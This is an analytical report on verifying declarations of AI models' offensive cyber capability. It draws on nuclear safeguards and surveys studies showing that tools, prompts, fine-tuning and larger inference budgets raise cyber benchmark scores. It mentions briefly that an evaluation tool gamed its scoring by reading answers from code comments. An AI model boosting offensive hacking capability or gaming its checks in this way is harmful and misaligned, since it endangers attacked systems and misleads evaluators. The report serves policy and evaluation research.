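# Latent AI Cyber Capabilities and the Limits of Verified Declarations

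## What is a verified declaration, and what would it say about an AI model's cyber capability?

In arms control, a declaration is a formal statement by a party to an agreement about what it holds or does. Verification is how the other parties gain confidence that the declaration is correct and complete. Governments have used both for decades to track nuclear material. It is a newer question whether they could work for an AI model's offensive cyber capability, meaning how well the model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

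Suppose a state declares that its best model solves 30 of 100 hard cyber tasks, and inspectors from another state run the same test on the same model and get the same result. A few months later, a team with a copy of the model gives it better software tools, lets it work longer on each task and trains it a little further on examples of similar work. It now solves 70. The declaration was honest and the test result was accurate, but 30 was a poor guide to what people could get out of the model.

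The numbers are hypothetical, but a jump of that size is plausible. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which one fixed model passed between about 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks, depending on the software around it.

The agreement is hypothetical too, as no agreement that requires states to declare the cyber capability of their AI models has come to light. Press coverage of the US–China talks up to 28 November 2026 mentions an incident channel (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*) and an understanding that humans stay involved in military AI decisions. Neither government has explained how that understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. These are only the best-covered talks. A UN process or a smaller treaty may contain something closer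 to a declaration requirement, and there may be further news in December.

### Correct and complete

The nuclear safeguards run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) show what checking a declaration involves. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, report what they have, and let the Agency check. A report to the Agency's board, IAEA (2013), describes a right and an obligation to verify that states' declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, which gives assurance that no one has diverted declared material to weapons. It is complete if nothing relevant is missing, which gives assurance that the state has no undeclared nuclear activities.

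An IAEA brochure compares checking a declaration's correctness to auditing a bank. The inspector compares a facility's records with what the state has reported, then confirms that the material is there by counting and weighing items, measuring their radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. The accounts for each facility close once a year.

Verifying completeness came later and is harder. Richard Hooper, who managed the reform that introduced it, recounts in the Agency's Bulletin, IAEA (2003), that inspectors used to tacitly assume a state's first report was complete. The discovery of a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq in the early 1990s ended that assumption. The system had reliably verified declared material but had little ability to find anything else. In 1995 the board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations,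 as a US Department of Energy (2021) timeline records. In 1997 it approved a model additional protocol, under which states declare much more (fuel-cycle research, buildings on nuclear sites, manufacturing, exports of specified equipment) and inspectors may go to more places.

With that material, analysts check whether the evidence about the state as a whole is consistent. They look at whether imports match the declared programme, whether production matches use, and whether dust from a declared building carries traces of a process the state never mentioned. Hooper acknowledges that none of this works without a good deal of cooperation. South Africa opened its records through a long and difficult process, and the Agency was able to reach a conclusion. North Korea cooperated at first, then less as problems surfaced, and when Hooper wrote, the Agency still could not draw any conclusion about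 whether the country's first report was complete.

The Agency's safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), defines undeclared material as material that a state *must declare* under its agreement but has not. A declaration is therefore complete only relative to a list of what must be declared, and someone has to have written that list correctly. The glossary also acknowledges that absolute assurance is not possible, and the Agency aims for credible assurance instead.

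The state that declared 30 out of 100 made a correct declaration, since the inspectors got the same result. Whether the declaration was complete depends on what the state knew. If its own engineers had already reached 70 with better tools, and the agreement asked for the best known result, the state left something out, much as it might leave out a store of uranium. Inspectors with access to test records and staff would have some chance of finding the higher score. But if nobody had done that work yet, there was nothing to leave out. Inspectors can search for undeclared uranium because it is stored somewhere, has a mass and sheds traces. Such methods do not obviously help them discover that a model would solve another 40 tasks under conditions that no one had set up by the day of the declaration.

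Existing proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly have a different focus. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, take "verify" to mean that states can detect non-compliance, and list ten methods, all for detecting unauthorised training runs or data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a scheme closer to the nuclear pair of tests. It checks that declared uses of AI chips, including the results of evaluations, are what the party claims, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

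The scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues covers computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for months, so the half that checks whether a declaration is complete is about computing power. It could miss better software built around an existing model, because building such software takes no training compute, as Riegler and colleagues point out in another context. Baker and colleagues also warn that robustly verifying a score below some limit doesn't settle whether the limit addresses the worry that led states to agree on it.

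### The model and the working system

Part of the difficulty is that "the model" can mean two different things. Training produces a set of weights, a very large file of numbers. A computer running those weights takes in text and produces more text, which does not by itself break into any computer system.

Before a model can carry out a cyber operation, or a test of one, someone has to build a working system around its weights. The core of that system is the scaffold, or harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure. The scaffold sends the model the task and a prompt, which is the written instruction on how to proceed. The model might reply with a request to run a command or open a file in a debugger. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the output to the record of the work so far, and sends that record back to the model. This loop repeats until the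 model submits an answer or exhausts its inference budget, which is the tokens, turns, time or money it may use on the task. (A token is the unit used to count the text a model reads and writes, about a short word or part of one.) Often a person also picks the target, notices when the model is repeating itself without making progress, and tells it to try something else.

Anyone can change all of these without altering the file of weights. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, does alter the weights, and it usually costs a small fraction of what the original training cost. An inspector could use a digital fingerprint of the weights to detect the fine-tuning in the opening case, but not the new tools or the longer running time.

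Elicitation is the general name for the work of drawing out a model's best performance, by prompting, tools, scaffolding, further training or more computing time. Some notation keeps the related terms apart. Write C(m, e) for the share of tasks that model m solves under elicitation e. The declared level, the degree of capability that a party states for its model, is then usually C(m, e₀), where e₀ is whatever the testers happened to do. A determined user with a given amount of skill, money and time can choose among many other values of e. Call the best result within that user's reach C\*. The elicitation gap is the difference:

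gap = C\* − C(m, e₀)

In the opening case the gap was at least 40 percentage points, since the team that reached 70 may not have found the best method either. The gap for a given model also varies, because C\* is higher for a well-funded intelligence service than for a hobbyist, and it rises for everyone when somebody publishes a better scaffold. Latent capability is the performance a model could reach with further work after training but has not yet shown. Once the team had demonstrated 70, performance up to that level was no longer latent, although the original weights had not changed.

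A score reported on its own is therefore incomplete. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation behind it as a claim about only one testing configuration. Developers know about this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' safety policies, quotes a developer that prepares its models for testing with the tools and scaffolding that a particular attacker might use. The reviewers commended the developer for considering that automated AI research could lead to unanticipated enhancements after training. They wanted more detail on how its assessments account for this, and on how the risk changes with reasoning models, where a user can often get better performance by paying for more computation. A tester who imitates an attacker can still only estimate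 C\*, using the tools available at the time.

### How testers measure cyber capability

Most of the numbers that a state might declare come from two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a short string, called the flag, where only someone who has solved a security problem can read it, such as in a protected file on a vulnerable server or inside an encrypted message. The model solves the task if it submits the right string. Scoring requires no human judgment, so a computer can score hundreds of attempts. The result is usually the share of tasks solved.

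Such a score means that this model, with this scaffold and this budget, can solve self-contained puzzles of a certain difficulty. Every puzzle has a solution, and the model has this information from the start, whereas a real attacker doesn't know whether an attack is possible. The score doesn't show whether the system could choose a target, string twenty such steps together, or stay unnoticed. It also depends heavily on which tasks the testers picked, so 30% on an expert set may indicate more skill than 90% on a beginners' set.

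A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which testers can safely let a system attempt a multi-step attack. The system must work from an initial foothold to a distant goal, and an early mistake can make later steps fail. Testers can record how many steps it completes or how often it completes the whole attack. Riegler and colleagues report results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In evaluations from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on the Institute's expert-level cyber tasks and completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. A second developer's model scored 71.4% and completed the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

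Range results are imprecise because they come from few attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, on a standard 95% confidence interval, so the difference between three successes and two is very weak evidence about which model is better. A persistent operator's chance of success can also be higher than the rate per attempt. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 30% of the time, five attempts would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. In a real network, however, the first failure might alert the defenders and prevent further attempts. A state could honestly declare "30%" or "83%" from the same underlying performance, depending on how many attempts it counts.

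The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies two ways cyber evaluations can understate real risk. A model working alone may fail a test because it gets stuck at a point that an attacker working with it would easily get past. Testers may also fail to elicit everything the model can do. For some models, third parties have reportedly used scaffolding to show greater cyber capability than pre-release testing had found.

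A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. If a model captures the flag, that system can do the task, provided the scoring is sound. Scoring is not always sound. An early version of the software that Riegler and colleagues used to find planted bugs reported a perfect result after reading the answers from comments in the code. A failure shows only that the system did not do the task on that occasion, and the same weights might succeed in a better system or with more time.

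### Three claims to examine

The trouble with declaring a capability level comes down to three claims, and none of them is beyond dispute.

1. *The level a model reaches depends on work done after training.* How much it depends is an empirical matter. If the gains were small, or ran out quickly, a state could declare its test result with a modest margin on top and other parties could live with that.
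2. *Tests give lower limits.* Riegler and colleagues call a provider's own evaluation a lower bound, since someone with a better scaffold, more computing power or a better feel for the model may exceed it. A method that gave a credible upper limit, even a loose one, would make a declared level far more useful.
3. *A declaration may be correct and still mislead.* It may even be complete by the terms of the agreement, if those terms ask only for results that the state has actually obtained. How badly it misleads depends on what the other parties take the number to mean, and the wording of an agreement can do something about that.

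## How do tools, prompts, training and computing time change what the same model can do?

Measuring the elicitation gap requires experiments that keep one model fixed, change its tools, prompts, training or computing time, and run the same tasks again. Some of the best-known jumps in cyber scores don't come from such experiments. For example, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, saw success on its hardest private tasks rise from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% late that year. But Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* used different models and scaffolds at each date, so the rise doesn't show how much any one model improved.

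Users can change a good deal about what a model can do without altering the model itself. Tools help because a model that only produces text has to guess what a program does when it runs, and often makes mistakes in exact arithmetic. With a debugger and a programming environment, it can observe the program running and calculate exact results. Someone has to write the software that connects the model to these tools, but copying it afterwards takes almost no effort. Improving the prompt takes even less work than adding tools. A better prompt can describe the kind of problem the model faces, or let the model reason at length before it answers.

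Fine-tuning needs examples of successful work and some hours on specialised chips, and it makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. Because it changes the weights, the result is only loosely "the same model". More computing time allows either a longer attempt, in which the model can notice and fix its mistakes, or more attempts. The user pays for computing time on every new task, whereas tools and fine-tuning are mostly a one-off expense.

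### Why cyber tasks suit this kind of improvement

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that efforts to improve a model's performance work unusually well for offensive cyber tasks. One reason is that success is easy to check. An intruder can tell when they have got into a system, and a correctly decrypted message is readable. With a reliable check, a method that works one time in twenty is still useful, because software can discard the failures without an expert looking at them. The successful runs can then serve as training examples.

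Extra computing time seems to help less when a model cannot check its own work. *More compute, more capability* (2026), a comparison of several fields by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that additional computing time helped most where a model could test its work, for example by running code. On a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within the usual computing budget.

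Money from cyberattacks could also pay for a lot of computing time. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware alone moves over a billion dollars a year from victims to attackers.

Retrying also requires a target that stays the same. An attacker with a copy of a program can study it on their own machine and reset it after each failed attempt, as often as they like and without anyone noticing. Wei and colleagues call such settings non-stateful because no changes to the target carry over from one attempt to the next.

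A live system, by contrast, may change in response to a failed attempt. A login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and a monitored network may block the attack's source address or start recording more activity. The attacker can't restore the original conditions, so a second attempt is harder than the first, if it is possible at all. Wei and colleagues treat these cases as allowing a single attempt, so any improvement has to come beforehand, on practice material. They point out that an attacker may be able to learn enough about a target to build and practise on an imitation of it.

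With the same tools and skill, a model can succeed often against software that the attacker can copy and much less often against a defended network. The tests in this section mostly measure the first situation.

### Tools and room to reason

Google gave an early demonstration in June 2024. Two months earlier, Meta had released *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a set of security tests for language models. Some of the tests give the model a small, randomly generated program that contains a flaw, and the model has to supply an input that triggers the flaw. No model did very well. *CyberSecEval 2* concluded that language models had "a ways to go" and were unlikely to disrupt attack and defence in their present state.

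Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought the format made the tests unrealistically hard. The model received the whole source file and had to give a single answer in a fixed format. It could not write out any reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss, and a human researcher would also do badly under those rules.

Glazunov and Brand had been developing their own system, Naptime, since mid-2023. It gives the model a browser for reading code, a Python environment for calculations, a debugger for watching the program run, and a way to submit answers, which the system checks automatically. The model may take up to 16 steps per attempt, and the system starts several attempts to pursue different ideas. Glazunov and Brand reported that the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflow tests (in which a program writes past the end of the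 memory set aside for it) and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a more varied group of memory errors.

The scores of 0.05 and 1.00 both appear to come from GPT-4 Turbo. Neither study gives a dated version, and a developer can change the version behind a name, so the two models may have differed a little. To check for this, Glazunov and Brand reran the original prompt. They got 0.02 on the buffer overflow tests, where the earlier study had 0.05, and 0.16 on the other group, the same as before. A change of version therefore can't explain the gains.

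The 0.24 is another matter. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16 on those tests in Meta's study, and the other OpenAI model in the comparison 0.14. Since Glazunov and Brand speak of new top scores, 0.24 is presumably the best result that any model had obtained, in which case the second headline compares two different models. Their full results allow a fairer comparison, with GPT-4 Turbo throughout:

| Tests | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
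|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Other memory errors, with a crash detector | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same, after a correction to the tests | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Tools and room to reason accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the buffer overflow tests. Twenty attempts with the original prompt scored only 0.20, and every success was a near miss that earned half marks. A single attempt with Naptime scored 0.71.

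The results for the other group are less clear. Glazunov and Brand had added software that detects memory errors more reliably, and this alone doubled the score from 0.16 to 0.32 with no change in what the model did. They also found that many of the generated programs contained an unintended, much easier way to cause a crash. After they removed it, the model scored 0.32 with the original prompt and 0.55 with Naptime, using twenty attempts. That gain of 23 percentage points is still large for a fixed model, but it is less than half of what "0.24 to 0.76" suggests.

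Weaker models gained much less. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.19 to 0.21 over twenty attempts. Glazunov and Brand suspect that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can combine several tools. The low scores were also partly due to their prompt, which had not mentioned that the task was to find and exploit a vulnerability. An honest tester using that prompt would have recorded 0.26 for Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash, but adding a sentence that explained the task raised its score to as much as 0.72.

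Allowing 32 steps per attempt instead of 16 also helped, raising the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro's score over twenty attempts on the memory error tests from about 0.6 to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand were cautious about these results because much of real vulnerability research is finding the right place to look, which such puzzles don't test.

### How to count repeated attempts

The difference between one attempt and twenty needs a measure, and the usual one is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Testers could make k attempts at each task and see whether any works, but the answer would depend heavily on luck. Usually they make a larger number of runs, n, count the successes, c, and calculate. The formula that Wei and colleagues use is

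pass@k = average over all tasks of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k runs, picked at random from the n that the testers made, are all failures. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one of them is a success.

Suppose the model solves a task in 3 of 12 runs. For a single attempt,

pass@1 = 1 − C(9, 1) / C(12, 1) = 1 − 9/12 = 0.25

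and for five attempts,

pass@5 = 1 − C(9, 5) / C(12, 5) = 1 − 126/792 ≈ 0.84

A quicker method treats 25% as the true success rate and calculates 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 0.76. That result is too low on average, because 25% is only an estimate from twelve runs. The formula corrects for this.

As with the cyber range attempts in the previous section, the same runs can support two declared levels, 25% and 84%. The higher figure suits a target that the attacker can copy. The lower figure suits a live system, though even 25% may be too high if the practice runs were easier than a real attack. Companies have not agreed on how many attempts (k) to use when reporting results. A comparison by Wei and colleagues shows that OpenAI used 12 for its o3 and o4-mini models, while Anthropic used 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

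Pass@k estimates can miss rare successes. If a model fails a task in all twelve runs, the formula gives zero for every k up to twelve, whether the model would succeed once in a hundred attempts or never.

### What eight GPU-hours can buy

Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker with a small budget could improve a model's cyber performance. They assumed the attacker had no stronger model to learn from and no expert advice, and could find out only whether a flag was right or wrong. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. They ran it in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 20 rounds of interaction per attempt.

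The tasks came from a security competition for high school students. Of the 100 tasks, 10 were broken, mostly because they relied on servers that no longer ran. Wei and colleagues divided the rest into 54 for practice and 36 for the test, with a similar spread of difficulty in each. At the start, the model solved an average of 58% of the test tasks on the first attempt, or about 21 of the 36.

They then tried five ways of improving the agent, with a budget of 8 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. This costs less than $36 at the rental prices they used.

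| Method | What changes | What it costs, or what 8 GPU-hours allow |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Nothing; the agent starts afresh each time | Up to 33 attempts at 20 rounds each |
| More rounds per attempt | The limit on interaction | 5 attempts at 50 rounds each |
| Prompt refinement | The model reads its last failed attempt and adds advice to the task instructions | Up to 15 refinements |
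| Self-training | The weights, fine-tuned on the model's own successes | 7.1 GPU-hours, including the test |
| Workflow refinement | The model redesigns the procedure its scaffold follows | About 2 GPU-hours per redesign, plus 1.3 for the test |

Within this budget, performance rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 0.58 to at least 0.81, or about eight more of the 36 tasks.

Prompt refinement worked best. It adds one step per attempt, in which the model reviews what went wrong and writes down what to stop doing and what to try next. This made the search more efficient than starting over with the same instructions. Repeated attempts and longer attempts also helped considerably, on this test and on two harder sets of tasks, but each addition helped less than the one before. Lengthening a single attempt stopped helping at 40 rounds, by which point the model was often repeating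 the same command.

Wei and colleagues ran the model once on the practice tasks, then fine-tuned it on only the 33 successful runs. After five passes through those runs, it did consistently better on the test tasks than the original model. After ten passes, its first attempts at the practice tasks improved further, but its answers became more alike, so additional attempts were less likely to find something new. Someone preparing for a single attempt at a live system would therefore want to train the model differently from someone planning fifty attempts at a copied program.

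Workflow refinement also produced better procedures than the original. The search was noisy, though, because the only feedback the model got on a redesign was an overall success rate.

The "more than 40%" gain compares the success rate of a single attempt with the best results from settings in which the agent could try many times, so part of the gain comes from the extra attempts. The gains were smaller against a live system because prompt refinement and repeated attempts were not available, and the remaining methods used up most of the budget before the agent reached the target.

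The test was also small. Solving one more or one fewer task changes the score by almost three points, and the confidence intervals reflect variation between runs but not the choice of tasks. The practice and test tasks came from the same competition, which favours self-training. The result from a 2024 model on high school puzzles doesn't show how large the gain would be for a current model on hard targets, but it does show that the gain need not be expensive. A state that wanted to leave a margin in its declaration for this kind of work could not assume that only well-funded actors would do it.

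### Longer runs and larger budgets

Until late 2025, there was a decent argument for testing with small inference budgets, because most models' performance levelled off quickly. They lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from errors, and kept failing when given more tokens. AISI and Irregular tested whether this was still true and published their results in March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

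AISI and Irregular each ran some of their own private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so AISI also used software that compacts the record of the work so far. This lets a run continue long after the full record would have exceeded that limit.

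Both older and newer models did better with larger token budgets, and the newer ones made better use of them. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in such tests.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. As a formula,

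S(T) ≈ S(T₀) + b · log₂(T / T₀)

where S is the success rate, T the budget, T₀ a smaller budget for comparison, and b the gain per doubling. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget grows by a factor of 25, which is log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 doublings, and the success rate by 25 points. That makes b = 25 / 4.64, or about 5.4 points per doubling.

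By the same formula, each further gain takes more tokens than the last. Going from 30% to 50% at that rate would take another 3.7 doublings, or about 660 million tokens per attempt. A straight line on a logarithmic scale also can't continue forever, because no success rate exceeds 100%, so a forecast from such a curve is only reliable near budgets that someone has tested.

Test runs currently cost little. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's average run cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Testers need many tasks and several runs of each, which raises the total. Seventy tasks with five runs each, at $10 a run, would cost $3,500, an inconvenience for a university group but negligible for a government.

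AISI and Irregular name several limits of their study. It covers only cyber tasks, and results from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, suggest that some software engineering tasks respond differently to larger budgets. The study can't separate the scaffold's contribution exactly from the model's. It included enough runs to show that budgets matter but too few to measure success rates precisely, so the curves and the points where they flatten could shift with more data.

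### Cost per success

Users deciding how much to spend can use a measure Irregular proposes, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at very small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both saw this pattern on their difficult tasks, and they suggest setting budgets near the point where cost per success is lowest.

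That is sensible advice for a tester who wants value for money, but a determined attacker may use a larger budget. In AISI's illustration, a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens works out at no more than 40 million tokens per success, while a 30% success rate at 50 million tokens could take as many as 167 million. The larger budget may use four times as many tokens per success and still be worthwhile if it solves tasks that the smaller one never does.

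Whether it does so depends on how success is spread across tasks, which an average doesn't show. If every task has a 5% chance of success per short attempt, 25 short attempts, which use the same 50 million tokens as one long run, would solve about 72% of tasks (1 − 0.95²⁵), far more than 30%. If instead 5% of the tasks are easy and the rest can't be solved within 2 million tokens, 25 short attempts would still solve only 5%. AISI's late solves suggest that at least some tasks can't be solved within 2 million tokens and need one long run.

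### Later results

AISI has since extended the study. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers seven benchmarks, two of them on cyber. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and the other is a cyber range called The Last Ones, the 32-step attack mentioned in the previous section. Success on the cyber tasks again kept rising as inference compute increased well past the usual budgets. The cyber data came from AISI's own earlier tests, so the paper is not an independent replication. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and describe the result as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit.

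In its summary of this work, AISI translates token budgets into a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. At 80% reliability on the capture-the-flag tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models at the time, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14.

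The likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed to succeed grew roughly in step with the time a skilled person would need. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest and most worrying tasks first. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In a separate evaluation, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving on AISI's cyber ranges at the limit of 100 million tokens.

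AISI still kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens for tracking progress over time. It explains that without the cap, the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The cap keeps the figures comparable between models, but AISI says they are too low. A state that copied such a figure into a declaration would understate its model's capability without fabricating anything.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) provide an independent check in *Beyond Success Rate*. They used Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions, and let each attempt spend up to $2.10 on the model. They then worked out from the records how many attempts would have succeeded with a limit of $0.80.

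Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points from the larger budget (from 55.6% to 74.4%), DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 10.3, and GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6. These gains equal about 13.5, 7.4 and 1.9 points per doubling of the budget. GPT-5.5 had little left to gain because it already solved 91.5% of the tasks with the smaller budget. A fourth model appeared to gain nothing, but this result comes from how the test was run, since the model's runs had stopped at $0.75 to begin with.

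These differences make it hard to add a standard margin to a declared level. Even on one benchmark with one scaffold, doubling the computing time does not improve scores by a fixed amount, so the margin would have to depend on the model and on how close its score already is to the top of the test.

In the DeepSeek runs, raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 also raised the average cost per solved task from $1.03 to $1.45. The additional tasks solved under the higher limit cost about $4.60 each. This open-weight model solved tasks through long attempts, averaging about 145 tool calls per attempt compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and it was still solving new tasks after 800 calls.

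A larger budget did not help defensive work in the same way. Kassianik and colleagues had the same DeepSeek model search security logs to answer questions about a past break-in. Doubling the budget from $2.10 to $4.20 moved its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the noise. They suspect that the extra money often buys more searches after the model has already missed the key piece of evidence. The test used one public dataset of 31 questions, and some models could answer around half of them without looking at any logs, so this is weak evidence about defence in general. But it suggests that the logarithmic rule applies only to some kinds of cyber task.

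The largest change in the study followed a change in access rather than in budget. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of the Cybench tasks in its first test, because it refused 106 of 117 attempts. After the testers' account passed a verification step at OpenAI, the model solved 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues caution that the date and the provider's systems had also changed, and the model's score on the defensive questions fell between the two tests. Even so, refusals caused most of the shortfall in the first score. A foreign tester with ordinary access might see 9%, while the company that trained the model, or its government, would not be held back by refusals.

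The clearest contrary result on long runs comes from outside cyber. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems with numerically scored solutions, such as packing shapes tightly or making code run faster. They compared the agents with a simple strategy of starting from scratch many times and keeping the best result. If one set of independent tries is ten times as large as another, the odds are ten to one that it contains the best result, which gives a fixed rate of improvement to measure the agents against.

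The agents improved faster than this at first but more slowly later, so at the largest budgets, starting a new session helped more than continuing the old one. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three sessions. By their ratings, the result would beat one long session about 82% of the time and ten short sessions about 89% of the time. Strong human contestants on similar problems did not slow down in this way and overtook the agents within days.

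It is unclear how far this applies to cyber tasks, where an attempt usually either succeeds or fails. If it does apply, a tester who puts the whole budget into one long run will record a lower level of capability than an attacker with a copy of the target would reach by dividing the same budget well.

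## Is the capability in the model or in the system built around it?

Most of the experiments so far kept the model fixed and changed the system around it. Anyone drafting a declaration also needs experiments that keep the system fixed and change the model. If the model accounts for most of the result, a state can declare what it has by listing its models, which are few and expensive to train, and an inspector can identify each one by the fingerprint of its weights. If the system matters more, there is no single object to list, because the same software might bring dozens of freely available models up to a worrying level, and its owner can copy or rewrite it in an afternoon.

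In 2026 this question became a public argument about one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and, through Project Glasswing, gave access only to a group of technology companies so they could find and patch flaws in critical software. Anthropic claimed a leap in finding vulnerabilities and in building exploits, which are working attacks that use them.

### Eight out of eight

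Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and fixes software flaws. Within two days of the announcement, he argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage in this field comes from the system and the security expertise built into it. He gave eight cheaper models the function containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased, a 17-year-old error in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. One model reconstructed it completely, another did so in part, and a third declared the code robust.

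Fort had done the searching for the models by giving them one function from an operating system with millions of lines of code. He had also supplied hints, such as telling the models in the OpenBSD prompt which kind of arithmetic behaviour to consider. He acknowledges that the scores are therefore an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in an autonomous scan. He replies that any good system narrows the search before the model looks closely, and that Anthropic's did so by having the model rank files by how likely they were to contain bugs.

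False alarms were a bigger problem. A reader noticed that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, so Fort ran seven of the models on the repaired code. They correctly called it safe in only 6 of 19 runs. A model that called everything vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test. If one function in a thousand had a serious flaw, and the models raised false alarms on the other 999 at the same rate of 13 in 19, someone would have to sift through about 680 false alarms for each real flaw.

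Recognising a flaw is also a long way from exploiting it. Fort asked the models how an attack might work and got some plausible sketches, but the models had no tools and ran no code, and he did not test their ideas. He acknowledges that building exploits may depend more on having a frontier model.

### Doing the search as well

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test without the narrowing. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models each whole file eight times and asked them to find the vulnerability. No run fully described either flaw. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 did best, naming the right function and part of the mechanism in two of eight runs.

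Semgrep then gave the models only the function. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of its mechanism in all eight runs. Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight earlier runs, but now found at least two of the flaw's three components in all eight.

Semgrep presents this result as a rebuttal of AISLE, and it does show that picking out the function was much of the work. But the weights were the same in both conditions, so the result also supports Fort's argument, provided that software can pick out the function. We can learn little from it about how much Mythos Preview added, because Semgrep didn't run that model.

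Fort then built a scanner for the search, described in *System Over Model*. It sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model, which writes a briefing on the file, looks for common kinds of memory error, and then reviews its own findings sceptically over several rounds. The model's only tool is text search. Across six models, the scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the full 1,653-line file. In 18 runs on the repaired file, it wrongly reported the flaw once.

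The small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly flagged the repaired function in all three of its earlier runs. In three runs inside the scanner, it never flagged the repaired function and found the real flaw twice. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in every run, compared with two partial successes in Semgrep's whole-file test. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Fort and Semgrep scored their runs differently and Fort wrote his prompts after the flaw was public. But the models and the file were the same, and the system around the models made a large difference.

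Finding new flaws is a fairer test than finding known ones. Fort ran the scanner over about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel and got hundreds of findings. He and AI coding assistants examined the 30 to 40 most promising, and several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and a suspected 26-year-old memory error was still under investigation when Fort wrote. All the work cost less than $100. But Fort expects the scanner to miss many of the flaws that AISLE's full system has found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

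In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security trainer clearbluejar reports independently running the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. One model's first run produced 30 findings, only one of which was a real defect, and it was not the known flaw. When clearbluejar repeated the scan on the relevant file, the same model found the known flaw in all 17 runs. The first run had therefore understated the model's ability to find the flaw.

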